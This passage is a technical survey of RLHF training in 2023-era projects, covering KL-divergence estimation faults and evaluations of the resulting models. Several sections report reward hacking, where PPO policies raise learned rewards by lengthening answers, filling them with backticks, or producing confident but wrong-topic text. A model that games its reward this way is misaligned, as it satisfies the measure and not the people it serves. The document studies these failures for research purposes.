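$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which was 250 tokens for Stack Exchange. The team compared the resulting policies with the supervised model, using a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The table shows how often the panel preferred each alternative, with the average token count of its answers in brackets.

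| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

PPO with a reward that measured only length did about as well as PPO with the reward models. With 500 prompts per setting, differences of one or two points are not meaningful. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators would not fully explain the result on WebGPT and RLCD, where the longest of eight supervised answers was longer than the length-trained policy's but did clearly worse. PPO must have changed something besides length in those settings. On Stack Exchange, by contrast, picking the longest answer was nearly as good as PPO with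 either reward, so the added length may explain the whole improvement.

The third row bears on repetition, because it shows the length-trained policies without the KL penalty. They wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but lost much of their advantage. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty had forced the policy to fill the space with more descriptive text instead of repeating itself. If so, the penalty can prevent some kinds of repetition. On Stack Exchange, where the backticks had appeared, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

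With the learned rewards, tripling the penalty to 0.12 removed most of the added length on WebGPT but hardly any on Stack Exchange, where answers still averaged 250 tokens. The reward there fell from 0.74 to 0.30, losing nearly two-thirds of its gain over the supervised model's 0.05. In all three settings, the annotators preferred standard PPO. Values above 0.12 made it hard for training to converge.

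Two more direct remedies were to skip updates on long answers and to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Both failed on Stack Exchange because the reward stopped rising during training. The team takes these failures as a sign that PPO depended heavily on length.

One Stack Exchange sample shows what a higher-reward answer could look like. A user asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. The supervised model replied with three placeholder links and a remark about more details. After PPO, the policy gave a confident numbered answer about Android, added a chatty "edit" like those Stack Exchange users write, and ended with a line of JavaScript. This reads much more like a good answer, but it is for the wrong operating system. One sample is weak evidence, and this one could have been worse than average.

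The study can't show how often the backtick problem returned, because the team generated the evaluation answers with TRL's default repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. The setting is sensible for comparing answers, but it would also suppress a long string of backticks.

### When code earns more than other answers

Code raises another problem besides the empty marks. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent (2023) found that their reward model scored code generation and question answering, two of the 61 tasks in the preference data, in clearly different ranges. They had expected the ranges to be similar. The standard loss allows this difference because it doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt.

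Peng and colleagues warn that the policy may carry patterns from code answers over to ordinary questions because code answers get higher rewards. Whether training encourages this depends on where the extra reward comes from. If the reward model adds 3 points to every answer to a coding question, the policy can't get more reward by putting code in other answers, because the extra points depend on the question, which it doesn't choose. The value function can also learn to predict the extra points and cancel most of them. If the reward model instead adds points to any answer that looks like code, the policy can get them on every question. StackLLaMA's backticks fit the second case. The difference between task averages that Peng and colleagues report could come from either.

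Their remedy, the Advantage Model, scores each answer relative to the reward the policy would be expected to earn on that prompt. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(a_c - a_r) - \log\sigma(m - a_c) - \log\sigma(m + a_r)$$

The scores of the preferred and rejected answers are $a_c$ and $a_r$, and the margin $m$ is 2.5. The added terms penalise a preferred answer that scores far above $m$ and a rejected one that scores far below $-m$. This keeps scores for different tasks in a similar range and makes very high rewards less likely.

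The team tested it on a 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model, which is much larger than any LLaMA and came from a different project. With the ordinary reward model, the reward rose during PPO while the policy's win rate over the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4, fell. Normalising the rewards with a moving average didn't prevent this, probably because a single average for the whole batch leaves the differences between tasks in place. The final results on general test prompts and on examples from the supervised test set were:

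| Reward used for PPO | General prompts: won / lost | Supervised examples: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| Advantage Model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Training with the ordinary reward model produced no net improvement on general prompts and clearly worse results on the kind of examples the supervised model already handled well. Training with the Advantage Model avoided that decline. This is good evidence that the scale of the scores matters even when their order hardly changes, since the two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 74.8% and 75.3% on the team's own data. It is weaker evidence about code, because the new loss function limits extreme scores on all tasks and the team didn't separate that effect from the balancing of tasks.

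### Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

A less accurate reward model can produce a better policy. Singhal and colleagues removed Stack Exchange pairs until the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. A reward model trained on the balanced data was right on 61.9% of test pairs, down from 70%, but its scores no longer rose with length. The policy trained with it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

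Some of the original reward model's accuracy probably came from favouring longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have been right on 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs. This shortcut helps on a test set of human answers, where length and quality are somewhat correlated, but PPO can make answers longer without making them better. The same may be true of code blocks, although nobody has tested this on StackLLaMA's reward model.

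Balancing did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD, annotators preferred standard PPO. For Stack Exchange, the team also tried adding pairs in which the worse answer belonged to a different question. This worked as well as balancing, and it raised the reward model's accuracy to 72.6% instead of lowering it. The resulting policy beat standard PPO 58% of the time, although its answers were as long as before.

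The feature that PPO exploits also depends on the data used to train the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it tended to give longer answers lower scores, and PPO didn't lengthen the answers. The answers still began to look strange after enough training.

Much better reward models remain vulnerable. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark can score optimised gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5. The same model scores random tokens low, so testing it on them would not have revealed the problem.

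## Why the KL estimate went negative

While training StackLLaMA, Hugging Face ran into repeated backticks and also a negative estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A negative estimate turns the KL penalty into a bonus.

Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. The code instead takes the tokens in the generated answers and averages the difference

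$$\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$$

The true KL divergence is never negative, even though the estimate for a single token can be. A policy that samples from its own probabilities generates more of the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does. These tokens have positive values, which outweigh the negative ones on average. This isn't guaranteed if the tokens are sampled from any other distribution.

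### How far below zero chance can go

The KL estimate is an average over a finite batch, so it can be slightly negative by chance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the simple sampling estimate has high variance and can be negative.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, measured the noise in this estimate for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. When their means were 0.1 apart, the true divergence was 0.005, but the estimate from one sample had a standard deviation 20 times as large. The average of 128 such estimates would be negative more than a quarter of the time. When the means were 1 apart, the true divergence was 0.5 and the standard deviation was twice as large, so the average of 128 estimates would almost never be negative.

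Small negative values are therefore harmless early in a run, when the policy is still close to the reference model. Larger ones are a different matter. If whole answers $y$ come from $\pi$, the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ averages at most 1. A positive quantity with that average can exceed 1,000 at most once in 1,000 draws. Applying the same reasoning to $n$ independent answers gives

$$P\left(\text{average estimate} \le -c\right) \le e^{-nc}$$

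where the estimate for each answer is the sum over its tokens. With 128 answers, an average of −0.1 or lower has a probability of at most 1 in 360,000. Someone who sees such a value can rule out bad luck and look for a fault in how the code generates or scores the answers.

### What the code measures when the tokens come from elsewhere

Let $q$ be the distribution that the tokens really come from. The expected value of the estimate is then

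$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{\pi}\right] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

If $q$ equals $\pi$, the last term is zero and the result is the true divergence. Otherwise the code wrongly subtracts a positive amount, and the result is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. In the extreme case, where the reference model itself writes the answers, the estimate is $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and the policy's reward increases as it moves further from the reference model.

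The text-generation function in Hugging Face's software has options that change the sampling distribution, but the code that later computes $\log \pi$ doesn't account for them. The *Training FAQ* in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library lists a minimum answer length and top-k sampling as causes of negative KL.

### A minimum length

A minimum length keeps the policy from stopping after a few words. The generation code enforces it by blocking the end token, the marker that closes an answer, until the answer reaches that length.

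Suppose that at some position the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1. To keep the example small, suppose there is only one other token, "and", with a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model. The true divergence at this position is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.76$$

With the end token blocked, the generation code can only produce "and", which scores ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The general formula gives the same answer, since $q$ puts all its probability on "and" and its divergence is therefore 0.11 from the reference model and 2.30 from the policy. At β = 0.2, the policy should receive an average penalty of 0.35 here, but it receives a bonus of 0.44.

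Twenty forced tokens like this would add 8.8 to the reward, whereas PPO raised the learned reward by only 0.89 in Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange experiment. The bonus has no upper limit. If the policy's probability for the end token rises to 0.999, each forced "and" contributes −6.80 to the KL estimate and adds 1.36 to the reward. Hugging Face warns that the actual reward can become very small compared with the KL term.

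The FAQ has described this case in two opposite ways. In the July 2024 version, the policy gives the end token a very low probability and all the others very high ones. In *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user quotes the FAQ as saying that the end token gets a very high probability and all the others very low ones.

The version in the forum question is right. If the example's probabilities are swapped, so that the policy gives the end token 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.9, each forced "and" has a KL estimate of +2.20 and lowers the policy's reward by 0.44. More generally, a policy that gives the end token less probability than the reference model does must give the remaining tokens more probability in total, so the average estimate over forced tokens is positive. The user understood that an estimate could be negative but couldn't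 see why these settings would make it so, and the July 2024 wording would have made the reason even harder to see.

### Top-k sampling

Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Both avoid odd word choices, but they prevent the policy's less probable tokens from being sampled.

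| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log of the ratio | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The average of the bottom row, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is +0.02, which is the true KL divergence. If $k$ is 1, the code always picks token A and the average is −0.22. If $k$ is 2, the average is −0.05.

The policy in the table spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model does. With $k$ at 1, this flattening doesn't change the text, which depends only on which token ranks first. If token A's probability dropped to 0.34, the policy would still generate the same text, but the estimate would fall to −0.39. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the top token's probability can drop much further while still ranking first.

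Top-k sampling can also make the estimate too high. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has a true divergence of 0.02 from the same reference model, but $k = 1$ gives an estimate of 0.18. So a positive KL curve does not prove that the sampling settings are harmless.

A project can keep top-k sampling and avoid the error by scoring both models under the same restriction. The code sets the excluded tokens' probabilities to zero for both models and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then scores the distribution that generated the tokens, so the expected estimate can't be negative. For the table above with $k$ at 2, the expected estimate is +0.02. For the blocked end token, it is zero because only one token was available. The drawback is that the code has to record which tokens it excluded at each position during the rollout.

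### Padding after the answer has ended

The forum user's version of the FAQ lists padding as a third cause. A GPU generates many answers at once, and the code fills those that finish early with padding tokens until the longest answer is done.

The policy doesn't sample padding tokens, so the KL estimate should exclude them. If the code doesn't mask them, each one adds $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a token that neither model would normally generate. Suppose the policy gives the padding token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.001. Each padding token then adds −2.30 to the estimate. An answer with 100 of them would make the estimate 230 too low, which would add 46 points to the reward at β = 0.2.

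An easy mistake in masking padding can make the KL estimate negative on its own. Most models of this kind have no padding token, so Hugging Face recommends using the end token for padding. If the code then masks every end token, it also removes the real one that the policy generated. In the minimum-length example without blocking, the end token contributes 0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98 to the divergence and "and" contributes −0.22, so masking the end token leaves only −0.22. The mask should keep the first end token and remove the ones after it.

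### What PPO learns from the bonus

Hugging Face says that exploiting a generation bug can be much easier than learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. How the policy exploits the bug is less obvious than it seems, because PPO treats the KL term as a constant after scoring the answer. If a forced "and" initially gets a bonus of 0.44, PPO raises the probability of "and", which shrinks the bonus.

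This correction lasts only until the value function learns to predict the 0.44. The token is then no better than expected, so its advantage is about zero, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the reference model at that position.

The lasting incentive probably comes through earlier tokens, since PPO credits each token with later rewards. Unmasked padding is the clearest case. In the example above, ending an answer early adds padding and therefore reward, so PPO reinforces the end token however bad the short answer is. With top-k sampling, the policy can gain by steering towards text where its token distribution is flatter than the reference model's, or by writing more of that text.

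Adjusting β during training offers little protection. The controller in OpenAI's 2019 code responds to a negative estimate as it does to a policy that has stayed too close to its starting point, by lowering β. If the estimate stayed negative, β would halve after about 135 batches of 256 answers. This would shrink the bonus for each token, but it would also shrink the real penalty.

### TRL's recommended settings

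Hugging Face recommends plain sampling from the policy's full distribution and says that it usually has no problems with these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `min_length` | −1 | Never blocks the end token |
| `top_k` | 0.0 | Turns off top-k sampling |
| `top_p` | 1.0 | Turns off nucleus sampling |
| `do_sample` | True | Draws tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one |
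| `pad_token_id` | The end token | Supplies a padding token for models without one |
| `max_new_tokens` | 32 | Limits the length of the answer |

A maximum length, such as 32 tokens, doesn't bias the KL estimate below zero the way a minimum does, because every token up to the cut-off still comes from the policy's own distribution. However, it leaves out any divergence the rest of the answer would have added.

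The company advises keeping the KL estimate between 0 and 10. If it turns negative, the company recommends returning to the settings above and checking whether the problem persists. TRL also prints a warning when the estimate drops too far that "this might be a precursor for failed training", with a request to check the generation settings and hyperparameters.

One user who got this warning described the run in *Unstable PPO training*, another post on Hugging Face's forum. The user was training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to answer questions from a given text. For the reward, the user took a model trained to predict whether a paragraph could answer a question and removed the final step, which kept its output between 0 and 1. Long texts used up the memory of four A100s. With shorter texts, TRL reported a KL estimate of −5529.82, and the run soon failed because some values had become invalid.

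Chance can't explain such a negative estimate. Even over a 500-token answer, the policy would have had to give each token, on average, 1/60,000 of the probability the reference model gave it. Sampling directly from the policy would hardly ever produce tokens with such low probabilities.

TRL also reported an average ratio of more than 2,000 trillion between the policy's current and earlier probabilities. PPO's clipping is meant to keep this ratio near 1, and TRL skips any batch where the average is above 10. Either the policy had changed drastically while training on one batch, or the code computed the two sets of probabilities in different ways.

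The user tried another number format, an explicit end token, different gradient settings and a minimum length, although setting a minimum length is itself a known cause of negative KL. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure. This is weak evidence that the damage built up through the updates, since a fixed scoring error would have shown up from the first batch. But the user never found the cause, and the unbounded reward could also have made training unstable.

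### OpenAI's fixed-length answers

OpenAI's 2019 code avoided all three problems. Hugging Face's *使用 PPO 算法进行 RLHF 的 N 步实现细节* (2023), the Chinese edition of its post on reproducing that code, describes how the code sampled from the whole vocabulary, with top-k and top-p turned off. The code generated a fixed number of tokens, continuing even after the policy had written an end token. That number was 24 for the style tasks, which trained the model to write positive or descriptive text.

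Every answer had the same length, so none needed padding, and the end token had no special role, so there was no need to block it. Every generated token was an ordinary sample from the policy. The disadvantage is that the model keeps writing after it has finished its answer. This wastes little at 24 tokens but would waste a lot in a chatbot, whose answers may need anything from ten tokens to several hundred.

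OpenAI's code handled endings separately. It looked for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut the text there and gave only the shortened version to the reward model. An answer without such a full stop got a fixed reward of −1. The policy could therefore learn to end its sentences in time without changes to the sampling. OpenAI's later summarisation code did stop at the end token.

Hugging Face's software normally stops generating at the end token. To copy the 2019 behaviour, the team had to remove both the end token and the padding token from the model's own generation settings, because removing them only from the settings passed to the generation function had no effect. The team's example also sets the minimum length equal to the maximum. This would ordinarily be a mistake because it blocks the end token, but it has no such effect here because no end token is defined.

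Generation and scoring can also easily differ in how they apply the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. OpenAI's code divided the model's raw outputs by this temperature both when generating text and when computing log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out of the scoring in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

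The other detail is that when padding precedes a short prompt, the code has to number the remaining tokens as if the padding weren't there. Otherwise, the model computes different probabilities for the same text. Hugging Face's generation function already does this numbering, and performance collapsed when the team also supplied the numbers itself.

### Estimates that can't be negative

A tempting alternative is to replace the estimate with one that is never below zero. Schulman compared three formulas, which researchers now call k1, k2 and k3. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

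$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The 2023 code uses the first estimator. The second squares the logarithm, so it can't be negative, but its average differs from the true divergence. In Schulman's examples with pairs of normal distributions, the error was 0.2% when the true divergence was 0.005 and 25% when it was 0.5.

The third formula, k3, adds $u - 1$ to k1. For samples from the policy, $u$ averages 1, so the addition doesn't change the average of the estimate. It cancels much of the noise, because $u - 1$ is large and positive where k1 is very negative. k3 is never below zero, because the logarithm of $u$ is never greater than $u - 1$. In Schulman's example with the smaller divergence, k3 cut the standard deviation from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times, without bias. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

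k3 is correct because $u$ averages 1, which is true only for samples from the policy. The table shows the results of all three formulas on the earlier examples.

| | End token allowed | End token blocked | Full sampling | Top-1 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True divergence | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Average k1 | 1.76 | −2.20 | 0.020 | −0.223 |
| Average k2 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
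| Average k3 | 1.76 | 5.80 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

When the end token is blocked, k1 gives a bonus and k3 gives a penalty more than three times too large. For top-1 sampling, k2 and k3 happen to be nearly right. With unmasked padding, k3 would add 6.70 for each token in the earlier example, so 100 padding tokens would reduce an answer's reward by 134 points at β = 0.2. The policy would then learn to avoid finishing early.

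PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, also warns, in general terms, that if the tokens come from some other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Switching to k3 would also make a sampling fault harder to notice, because a negative k1 average points to one, while k3 only produces a positive number that may be far too high.

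Even with correct sampling, k3 isn't always less noisy than k1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that k3's variance can be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails. In the minimum-length example with the end token allowed, k3 is only slightly noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.35 compared with 1.32 for k1.

A more expensive method does correct the value at each position. Instead of using only the sampled token, the code can sum over every possible next token:

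$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

This is the exact divergence for the next token, so it gives 1.76 and 0.02 in the examples whatever the generation code does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* builds on this kind of averaging with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. If sampling is faulty, the earlier text may come from the wrong distribution, so the total for an answer isn't exact, but it can't be negative.

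The full sum requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, propose a sum that needs less computation because it concentrates on the most probable tokens. Leaving out the other tokens entirely could make the estimate negative, since the term for token A alone is −0.09 in the top-k example.

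### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Research since 2025 has shown that a correct KL estimate isn't enough either, because training depends on the estimate's gradient, which determines how the weights change. The 2023 projects put k1 in the reward, as InstructGPT had, but newer methods often add a KL term directly to the training loss. The best-known of these is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function.

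The two placements give different gradients. With k1 in the reward, the average push from the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which is what the penalty should do. With k1 in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself. The reference model is frozen, so its term disappears, leaving

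$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. A penalty placed this way therefore adds noise but has no restraining effect on average, even though k1 is an unbiased estimate. Tang and Munos (2025) confirmed this with a small simulation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, where updates that should have brought two distributions together let them drift further apart.

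They also found that differentiating k3 minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Both directions are zero when the two models give the same probabilities, but they lead to different policies when training also includes a reward. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 is the only biased one of the three estimates. Liu and colleagues proved that, for fresh samples from the policy, using k2 in the loss is equivalent to using k1 in the reward.

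Their analysis also shows how the strength of the penalty differs. Each number below scales the push on a token's probability, and a positive number means the penalty lowers that probability.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
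| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

With k3 in the loss, the penalty barely grows once the policy overuses a token by a factor of ten, which is when it is most needed to limit reward exploitation. In the rare cases when the policy samples a token it has nearly stopped using, the penalty can push it very strongly.

*A Comedy of Estimators (2025)* tested the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training them to solve mathematical problems:

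| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The third row matters most for someone trying to fix negative KL in a 2023 PPO loop, since swapping k1 for k3 in the reward looks like the smallest possible repair. For a single token, the resulting gradient works out as that of

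$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second term pushes the policy away from the reference model. While the two models are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the penalty almost cancels out. When the models are further apart, the second divergence can be larger than the first, and the penalty then rewards the policy for moving even further away, which probably explains the collapse.

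Configurations with the correct gradient also produced models that did better on the training task and on other tasks. The benefit could be larger or smaller for chatbots, because these experiments checked answers automatically against known solutions and had no learned reward model to exploit. Tang and Munos found that the correct gradient made a significant difference when the divergence was large.

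Tang and Munos name TRL among the libraries that their findings may affect, but their warning concerns code that differentiates the KL estimate. The StackLLaMA-era PPO loop subtracted the estimate from the reward instead. Each token also affects the divergence of the tokens after it. A loss that treats tokens separately misses this effect, but PPO's advantage estimate includes later KL penalties, though with less weight on distant ones. The formula in the 2023 code was sound, and the estimate went negative because of how the code generated and scored the tokens.

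### When the generator and the trainer disagree

By 2026, the same mismatch had become a major concern for a different reason. Large training runs use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with the same weights and plain sampling, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to a token. The tokens then come from a distribution $q$ that differs slightly from the training program's $\pi$, and the KL estimate is too low by $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$.

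Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) of Ant Group and the National University of Singapore report that the problem is worse in large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. This is probably because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different component, so the two programs effectively run different calculations.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how this has changed the way developers restrain their models. Several recipes for training agents that use tools, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty. Lambert and colleagues tested a small one for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and didn't occur with fewer than five.

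In these runs, the more urgent danger is drift between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data. Long tasks increase this drift because the weights may change while an agent is still working. PPO's clipping was meant to control the drift, but it depends only on the probability ratio for the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, even though less than 0.1% of the total probability has moved.

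A newer method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), estimates how much probability has moved and drops a token from the update when the shift is too large. Lambert says GLM-5 and Kimi use related rules, which also remove the gradients of suspect tokens instead of clipping them.

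## What tests of the finished models showed

The most informative test of PPO compares the finished model with the supervised model it started from, since PPO is the only difference between them. Hugging Face and HPC-AI Tech apparently never published such a test. CarperAI did, though for models outside the LLaMA family, and other researchers ran some of the missing tests.

### Claims without a comparison

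For StackLLaMA, Hugging Face published a reward curve and a demo. The curve shows that PPO raised the reward model's score, but the score can also rise when answers get worse, as it did in the runs where the model filled its answers with backticks. The demo let visitors judge single answers, but they couldn't tell what PPO had added without seeing the SFT model's answers to the same questions.

Hugging Face's library documentation refers readers to the blog post for the evaluation, but the post treats evaluation as a later step. According to *StackLlama*, anyone who wants to put such a model to real use must still compare it with others, for example by ranking answers from different versions. Hugging Face had released the SFT and PPO adapters, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could have done this. The nearest substitute for such a comparison is Singhal and colleagues' re-creation, in which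 PPO beat the SFT model but a reward for length alone did just as well.

HPC-AI Tech made a much bigger claim in its announcement, published by Synced, that ColossalChat achieved "comparable results to ChatGPT and GPT-3.5" with under 10 billion parameters. The evidence is a few sample answers: a general-knowledge quiz, a reply in Chinese, an email and an algorithm. A model of almost any average quality could produce a few answers like these. One that matched ChatGPT on only one prompt in five would produce about four in 20 attempts.

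The same announcement says that Coati, the model behind ColossalChat, could still improve in some scenarios because computing power and data were limited. No scored evaluation of Coati seems to have followed. The announcement's comparison of Coati to ChatGPT is probably wrong as a general statement, since OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B models, more than twice the size of the largest Coati, still fell far short of ChatGPT on coding.

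StableVicuna is also hard to judge. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison with its own SFT stage, and comparing it with Vicuna wouldn't isolate the effect of PPO, because CarperAI gave the model another round of supervised training before PPO.

### Human tests of trlX's models

The human tests in *trlX* are the best that any of the three projects published. All the tested models are based on Pythia or GPT-NeoX, not LLaMA.

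For the assistants, annotators saw a prompt with two replies, one from the PPO model and one from the SFT model of the same size, and chose the more helpful one. The instructions defined a helpful reply as easy to understand, on topic, to the point and satisfying. If a user asked for something harmful, annotators had to ignore the harm when choosing, so the win rates don't measure safety.

PPO won at least 60% of these comparisons at all four sizes, from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. In a similar test on summaries of Reddit posts, it won more than 70% at 6 and 20 billion parameters. The paper is less clear about the smaller summarisers. It reports "greater than 10% win-rates" for PPO and ILQL at most sizes, which presumably means a lead of more than 10 points, because a 10% win rate would mean losing most of the comparisons.

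The paper doesn't say how many comparisons it used for these figures. If there were 100 per model, a result of 60% would be compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. But PPO was preferred for all four assistants, so the overall preference is probably real even if the individual figures are rough.

Comparing a PPO model with an SFT model of the same size is a good way to measure what PPO adds, but it shows little about how good the PPO model is. A 160-million-parameter assistant can beat its SFT version 60% of the time and still be useless. InstructGPT's test against the much larger GPT-3 was more relevant to someone choosing a model.

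ILQL, the offline method, also won at least 60% of its dialogue comparisons while using a small fraction of the compute. Its summaries were shorter than those of PPO and the SFT model, but annotators often preferred them to the SFT model's because they covered the key points better, which suggests that the annotators weren't simply rewarding length. ILQL's results also weaken the case for PPO, although the team still considered PPO the stronger method overall.

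The team also scored the 6.9-billion-parameter summarisers with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The SFT model scored slightly higher than the PPO model. OpenAI had seen the same trend in its earlier summarisation work, so ROUGE probably doesn't measure what people like about the PPO summaries.

*trlX* concludes that its win rates are comparable to those in the original research. This is plausible for the larger summarisers, since InstructGPT won about 73% against its supervised baseline. But the OpenAI figure that the paper plots next to its summarisation results comes from a different test, a comparison with human-written summaries.

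Outside researchers got a smaller margin when they started from one of CarperAI's own models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or PPO. For comparison, the researchers ran PPO on CarperAI's GPT-J summariser, apparently with a modified version of trlX. The table shows how often each alternative beat PPO's summaries at temperature 0, the setting at which PPO did best.

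| Alternative | Human judges | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| PPO, temperature 1.0 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the PPO model to the SFT model about 57% of the time. With 122 responses, the true rate could be between 48% and 66%. GPT-4's judgments favored PPO around 70% of the time in the same comparison. A language model used as a judge can therefore make a narrow lead look clear, and most tests of these models used such judges.

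The last row shows that the sampling setting had a larger effect than PPO itself. The same PPO model lost about five times out of six when it sampled its summaries at temperature 1.0 instead of always taking the most probable token. The team found that PPO could fall to the level of the untrained GPT-J at high temperatures. Someone who downloaded a PPO model and set the temperature too high could easily have concluded that the training had failed.

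### Where the benchmark losses came from

On standard benchmarks, most of the trlX assistants did worse than the base models they came from. These are the scores for Pythia 6.9B:

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO alone | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| LAMBADA | 0.564 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.605 | 0.557 |
| HellaSwag | 0.488 | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
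| ARC Easy | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.654 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.319 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 0.312 | 0.301 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.250 |

SFT cut the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by more than four-fifths. PPO after SFT barely changed the score, and PPO applied directly to the base model left the base model's score almost intact. The trlX team concluded from this that the "alignment tax", the loss of benchmark performance from turning a model into an assistant, is mainly due to SFT.

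SFT clearly lowered the scores in this experiment. It is less clear that SFT in general is to blame, because the two kinds of training differed in other ways:

- The learning rate for SFT was 0.00005, between 6 and 50 times the rates the team used for PPO.
- PPO trained only some of the layers, while SFT apparently trained all of them.
- PPO had a KL penalty that held it close to its starting model, and SFT had nothing similar.

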